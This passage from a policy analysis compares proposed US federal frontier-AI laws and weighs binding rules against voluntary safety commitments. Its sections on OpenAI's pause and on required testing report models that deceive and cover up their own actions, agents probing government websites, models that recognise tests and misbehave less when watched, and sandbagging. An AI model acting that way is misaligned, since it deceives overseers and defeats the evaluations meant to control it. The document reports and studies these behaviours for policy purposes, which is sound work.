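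On November 19, Trahan released a section-by-section summary of a version that would make the federal rules a minimum for states instead of a maximum. It would preempt only state laws that are less protective, according to Broadband Breakfast. The federal 72-hour deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline. If California later required an independent laboratory to test each model for biological uplift, that law would survive under Trahan's version but not under the July text.

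Trahan also wants developers to report more kinds of incident, and to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to develop their own successors largely without people. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on and that Trahan might proceed without him. She had not released the full text by November 29, so it was unclear how officials would compare a state law that was stricter in one respect and weaker in another.

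### The arguments over the FRONTIER Act

Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill would set state laws aside immediately, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this objection. If it became law on July 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December 2027 to write licensing rules, and developers would not need federal frameworks or audits until July 2028. If the first suitable verifier got its licence in July 2028, very large developers would not have to hire one until July 2029. The states could lose the power to enforce their own rules in the meantime.

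Even some supporters wanted to close this gap. In an endorsement on Capitol Releases, a site that carries congressional press releases, one asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready and to clarify the audit rules. Congress could keep the state laws in force by adding one sentence that delays the preemption clause, whether the federal standard is a floor or a ceiling for state rules.

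Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticized the bill for letting a company decide whether the benefits of a dangerous model outweigh its risks. The verifier would review that judgment but usually could not block the release. This is a serious weakness for biological risk, because the developer would get the revenue while the public would bear most of the harm from an epidemic. The emergency power would reduce the problem only if the Secretary learned of the danger in time and was willing to act.

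Supporters want one set of rules for the whole country. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, praised the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, later supported the July bill, according to another release on Capitol Releases. The sponsors had spent seven weeks revising the text and narrowed its effect on state law.

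Technology companies could lose much of that uniformity under Trahan's floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by CCIA's chief economist that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of the frontier laws.

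The White House is another obstacle. It has been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), and has asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. Trahan's version would be stricter than the July bill and leave more state law in place, so it seems more likely to be vetoed.

### The American AI Security Act

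Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require government testing before release, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Intelligence Committee.

The Commerce Department would write the regulations for covered models, working with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also give it information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

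The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but could deploy it anyway if the government missed its deadline.

That rule protects companies from an agency that delays indefinitely, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released because the agency is short of staff. Suppose the NSA received six models in the same month and had enough biologists to examine three. Developers of the other three could release them after the time limit even if early results looked bad. Congress could keep the deadline but let officials ask a court for more time when they have specific evidence of danger.

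Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. This is convincing when applied to secret cyber tests but less so for biology, because the NSA specialises in electronic intelligence and would need help from biologists elsewhere in government or outside it. CAISI and its British counterpart have already tested models on biological tasks.

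The review would provide information to officials rather than the public. MeriTalk's account mentions no duty to publish results and no clause on state law. If the bill contains no such clause, the state frontier laws would remain in force unless they conflicted with the federal review.

### Narrower bills, drafts and outlines

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) concerns systems already in use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, and it is in the Homeland Security Committee. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and they would have to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

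The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January. He is also drafting a broader bill that would set minimum federal standards for testing, audits and disclosure.

An older Senate bill, S. 2938 from 2025, would create an AI testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the programme's requirements, which include giving officials detailed information about how the developer trained and built the model. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

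Anthropic has given members of Congress a private draft of its own bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. If a developer of very large models earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research, it would have to test those models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly. The draft would also protect whistleblowers and override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports.

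Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act first and face a court later. Anthropic's procedure gives companies better protection from arbitrary decisions, but it could delay action by days in an emergency. Anthropic has a clear interest in the question after its models were suspended in June.

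Two unrelated proposals share the name SAFE AI Act. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, included one in a policy framework in July. His proposal would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, and would ban software designed to get around the models' safety controls. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for the other in November.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has written a framework that would require developers to promptly report serious incidents, including loss of control of AI agents and failures of critical safeguards. A separate Senate draft relies on a duty of care, so courts might judge a company's precautions only after someone had been harmed, as in negligence law.

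The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further than any of these. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include being able to speed up AI research, break into secured systems or keep running when a person tries to shut it down, according to Crowell & Moring. A pause would prevent some dangers without anyone having to measure them first, but it would also stop useful work on models that pose little biological risk.

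The table compares the main proposals. "None reported" means that published accounts of a proposal mention no such rule.

| Proposal and stage | Who is covered | Testing | Biological risk | Disclosure | Power to stop a release | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: introduced, in committee | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | By the developer, with outside auditors and verifiers | Part of the definition of catastrophic risk | Public frameworks and reports; incidents to Commerce | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | Ceiling in three areas |
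| Trahan's revisions: summary only | No change reported | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | No change reported | Wider incident reporting | No change reported | Floor |
| American AI Security Act: introduced, in committee | Models that Commerce regulations define | By the NSA before release | Part of the NSA review | Information to the NSA | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | None reported |
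| AI Kill Switch Act: introduced, in committee | Costly systems with high revenue | None reported | None reported | Incidents to Homeland Security | Shutdown order after a covered incident | None reported |
| Anthropic's proposal: private draft | Large developers of very large models | By the developer and outside evaluators | One of three grounds for blocking a model | Public plans and reports; incidents to Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Overrides some laws |
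| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act: introduced | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | None reported | None reported | None reported | Ban on release and pause in development | None reported |

### A model that gives serious biological uplift

Suppose a very large developer plans to release a new model on March 1. In its last round of tests, people with ordinary science degrees get much further towards making a dangerous virus with the model than with the internet alone. Testers also get past the model's safeguards within an hour. Nobody has misused the model, and the company still wants to release it on time. Assume each proposal has become law and is fully in force.

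The **FRONTIER Act** would require the company to follow its own framework. If the framework promised to hold back such a model, the company could face fines of up to $1 million a day and a court order for releasing it. If the framework allowed the release, the company would have to publish the test results by March 1, with dangerous details removed.

The bad result would not be a reportable incident, because nobody had stolen the model, lost control of it or suffered harm. The Commerce Department would probably learn of the danger from the company's verifier, which would have access to the tests. A smaller developer would have no verifier, so the department might not find out until it published its report on the day it released the model.

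If the Secretary issued a provisional order on March 1, the company would have until March 11 to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to decide by April 10 at the latest. A final order issued that day would last until July 9, unless the company fixed the problem earlier or the Secretary renewed the order. The company might argue that a model nobody outside the company has used poses no "imminent" risk. The Secretary could respond that the risk was impending because the company had set a release date.

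Under **Trahan's revisions**, the federal procedure would probably be similar. If a state had banned the release of models with this level of biological uplift, its attorney general could also try to enforce that ban.

**The American AI Security Act.** If the company gave the NSA access to a covered model on March 1, it could not release the model that day. The agency would have until March 31 to finish its review, or April 30 with an extension. It might recommend better filters and limiting access to vetted researchers, and the company would generally have to adopt those measures before release. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could release the model without the measures, despite its own test results.

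Under the **AI Kill Switch Act**, the company would probably have no duty to report the finding, because a new model has no revenue from the previous year and the dangerous behaviour occurred during structured testing. The Department of Homeland Security might have no power over the model until it had earned enough money and been involved in a covered incident.

Under Anthropic's draft, an outside evaluator that considered a model's risk imminent would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to halt the model. Biological weapons are among the listed grounds for a halt, but the government would still have to show a near-term risk of harm on the scale the draft requires.

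Among the other proposals, S. 2938 would keep the model off the market until the company met the requirements of the Energy Department's programme. Warner's proposal would provide a testing process led by NIST. Cantwell's framework might require the company to report that its safeguards had failed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could stop the model through its general pause on advanced AI, even if the company had never tested the model for biological uplift.

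A developer could also avoid much of this by letting only its own staff use the model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use most clearly, through its verifiers and emergency orders. The NSA review would begin only when the company prepared to deploy the model, so an employee or a thief might have access to its biological capabilities for months before the government examined them.

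## Would binding rules do better than voluntary commitments?

Binding rules would probably do better at getting every leading developer to run basic tests, publish the results and report incidents. They would do less to establish whether a particular model is safe, because the tests often cannot show that. The evidence for both points is indirect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that most AI rules, binding or voluntary, are too new for anyone to have compared their results. The EU has been able to fine frontier developers only since August 2026. Researchers have mostly measured how well companies keep their voluntary commitments.

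### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments that companies made to the Biden White House into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models misbehave. They looked for answers in documents that the 16 signatories had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

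The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 had published nothing that counted toward that score. (The paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had tested for every kind of risk in the pledge.

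Some companies with low scores may have kept their promises without publishing proof. The companies had not promised to do so for most commitments, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some high scores are also misleading. The average score for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92%, but half of the companies passed automatically because they made no models that produce either.

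The study cannot show whether the pledge changed signatories' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, but the first group may already have been doing more of this work.

### The frameworks promised at Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that month that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed some part of the promise. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 frameworks in March 2025, including a draft from xAI. By August there were 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Four more companies had joined the commitments by then, so at least eight of the 20 signatories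 still had no framework.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored those 12 documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised far more by copying what others had already committed to.

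State laws can enforce only what companies promise in their frameworks, and most of the 12 companies wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 a score of zero on internal audit. They judged only what the companies had written, so a company could behave better or worse than its score suggests.

For the Future of Life Institute's newer and broader *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the experts share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out. The grades therefore reflect a strict view of what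 is adequate. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds, a finding that outsiders can check more easily than the grades.

The index also contains weak evidence that law works. Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. Mistral, a French company under the strictest of these laws, had no framework and came last. But the experts graded it before the European Commission could fine anyone, so its result is little evidence of how companies respond to enforcement. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls.

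### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its safety framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It replaced that framework on February 24, 2026. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company now promises to delay a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in only two situations:

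- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The delay lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one is careless, though that may be when the public most needs somebody to stop.

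Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological misuse and promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months. Williams and Freund were at first critical of the change but became more positive. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old framework already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had not adopted similar ones. The old framework also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have got the impression that the company had bound itself.

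California's law had been in force for nearly eight weeks but did not prevent the change, because companies may rewrite their frameworks. In any case, Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document.

Anthropic's reasoning is a better argument for binding rules than for voluntary commitments. If no company can stop alone, better promises will not help, but a rule that applies to all of them might. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down without regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

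### OpenAI's pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI stopped work twice without a legal order. It paused training of its latest models, and the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites. According to Sanger, days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had shown high levels of deception, including covering up its own actions.

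Both decisions slowed OpenAI down in a very competitive market, so they count against the view that companies act only when legally required to. But OpenAI made them after a summer of embarrassing hacks and while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating it. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these pressures mattered, or whether OpenAI would have made the same decisions without them.

OpenAI also ran the tests, decided what level of deception was too high, and could have changed its mind. If a competitor had found the same behaviour in its own model, no federal law would have required it to stop. A binding rule would have added little in OpenAI's case, but it would matter more for a developer that saw the same results and wanted to release the model anyway.

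### What a required test can establish

It is much easier for a test to show that a dangerous capability is present than that it is absent. A single working attack on a bank's software shows that a model can write one, but if the model fails, the testers may have prompted it poorly, given it the wrong tools or stopped too early.

Testers' failure to get dangerous help from a model also doesn't prove that others will fail. Suppose testers make 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, because at that rate all 300 attempts would fail in about one test out of 20. If malicious users then made 10,000 similar attempts, about 100 could succeed. Real attackers also learn from their failures and share methods that work, so even this estimate may be too low.

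Results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. On SecureBio's virology test, for example, recent models working alone scored about twice as high as beginners using AI. A company that tested only with beginners could honestly report a much less alarming figure. The leading developers test versions of their models trained not to refuse, and give those versions tools and software that let them work in steps. The Future of Life Institute's experts found xAI's efforts weak by comparison. They also found that none of the nine companies had run a trial of how much its current flagship model helps people do harm.

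A developer could satisfy a law that said only "test for biological risk" by running a cursory test. To be worth much, the law would have to require that testers get a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, have a minimum amount of time and computing power, and report how much of each they used.

Models can also recognise tests. In 2025 a team led by Joe Needham showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models may well be better at this.

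A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test measures how the model tends to behave. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in September 2025 that special training had cut covert misbehaviour by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. They also found that the model misbehaved less when it identified a situation as a test, so part of the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. Anthropic says it can give no guarantees about a technology that may increasingly "detect and manipulate testing". A model could also hide a capability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

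These limits have already affected decisions about biology. In its announcement of the new framework, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models pass most of the quick biological tests. The company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the test results don't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials have been too slow to settle the question.

Anthropic says it responded to the doubt about uplift by adding safeguards. Another company could see the same results and decide not to add any. A statute could dictate what companies must do while the doubt remains. Congress could, for example, require strong biological safeguards on any model whose developer cannot rule out serious uplift. That rule would work with today's imperfect tests, whereas a ban on only those models with proven uplift would rarely apply.

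### Who pays the auditor

When companies run their own tests, someone else has to check them. The Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company gets truly independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay some of their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers can publish freely. Outside testing can also happen too late. OpenAI said it was completed only after a period of broad use inside the company, so the results could not inform that use.

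For an audit to be useful, the auditor has to see unredacted test results, use the model without its safeguards, and read records of how staff and agents use it internally. The auditor also has to be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion.

Anthropic's rules for its outside reviewers meet several of these conditions. Reviewers get a report with almost no redactions and publish their comments, normally within 30 days. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their income should not depend entirely on AI companies. But Anthropic requires this review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information. In February it said its current models did not yet require such a review. A separate outside review each year checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures.

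The best evidence on who should pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories then cut their pollution.

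The result counts against the current systems, because developers will choose and pay their own auditors in Illinois, and the White House Accord doesn't prevent them from doing so. A federal law could instead charge developers a fee and have an agency assign the auditors. Even then, AI would be harder to audit than smoke from a chimney. An inspector can measure the smoke again and compare the number with a legal limit, but experts don't yet agree on what to measure in a model.

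There may also be too few auditors. Anthropic wrote in February that no well-established organisations exist for the kind of review it wants. Illinois will require its first audits from January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for publishing its criteria for recognising qualified verifiers. Williams and Freund suggest that a company could help by promising to hire auditors, because that would show investors and researchers that there is demand for audits. A legal duty would create that demand more reliably, but if it began too soon, companies might have to hire whoever was available.

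### The objections to a federal mandate

**Cost.** The available figures suggest that testing and reporting are cheap for AI companies. The Commerce Department expected its abandoned reporting rule to occupy only two or three people across the whole industry. Even the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial with beginners would equal less than 0.4% of annual revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Anthropic says it put its current biological safeguards in place at reasonable cost.

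Stronger measures could cost far more. Anthropic cites a RAND finding that protecting model weights from the most capable nation-states is "currently not possible" for a company. The largest potential cost is the value of useful work lost if a rule delays or restricts a harmless model, and nobody appears to have published a good estimate of it.

A rule that only big companies can afford to follow can protect them from competition. In comments to Axios, Mistral warned about a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone. The White House scores give this worry some support. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. A law that copied the members' practices would therefore require more new work from the other companies. Congress can limit this harm with revenue and spending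 thresholds, as the states have done. It could also pay for shared tests, so that small developers with very capable models don't have to design their own.

According to Sanger, the Trump administration argues that regulation would invite China to overtake the United States. This is a strong argument against a long pause by American companies alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in 2026 that they could support a pause, but only if competitors in other countries also stopped.

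This objection is much weaker against a duty to test. A 30-day review would delay a release by a month at most, and by less if it ran alongside the company's own preparations. Congress can also pass a domestic testing law without China's consent, so it need not wait for an international agreement. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, says the Accord is far better than waiting years for such an agreement. He is probably right about the wait, because the Biden administration needed about 18 months to get Beijing to agree to a single sentence about AI and nuclear weapons.

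One objection to binding rules is that they could be outdated by the time they take effect. Anthropic's experience supports this. It tried to list the safeguards that future models would need, but gave up the method after two and a half years as "overly rigid". A statute would be much harder to correct than a company policy. However, Wang and colleagues found that vague commitments were almost impossible to judge, and want future ones to specify what counts as fulfilling them.

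Congress could combine some of the force of binding rules with some of the flexibility of voluntary commitments by dividing the work between a statute and an agency. The statute would set the requirements that change slowly: which dangers developers must test for, who sees the results, and what happens after a bad result. The agency would update the tests and thresholds. This depends on the agency having enough skilled staff, and a later administration could let the tests become outdated.

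A federal law could not stop a foreign company from publishing a model's weights. For biological misuse, this may be the hardest objection to answer, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. American rules would still cover many of the most capable models, and would give the public some protection while open models lag behind them. Once open models catch up, measures such as DNA screening become more important than rules on developers.

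### Facts and values

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. A laboratory trial would show how much current models help beginners. Regulators could assign auditors to some developers at random, let others choose their own, as in Gujarat, and then compare the reports. In a few years, the EU's records may show whether the prospect of fines changed how companies test and whether the rules delayed releases.

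Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Suppose experts agreed that a new model would save 2,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research. They also agreed that each year it had a one in 1,000 chance of helping someone start an epidemic that killed a million people. On average it would cause 1,000 deaths a year and prevent 2,000. Some people would release it for that reason. Others would object that a company has no right to expose people to such a disaster without their consent, or would give extra weight to irreversible harm.

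Each developer now decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, usually without stating the limit. All 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning. More testing cannot set that limit, because it depends on how much danger people are willing to accept in return for the benefits, and on whether a company, an agency or Congress should decide that for them.
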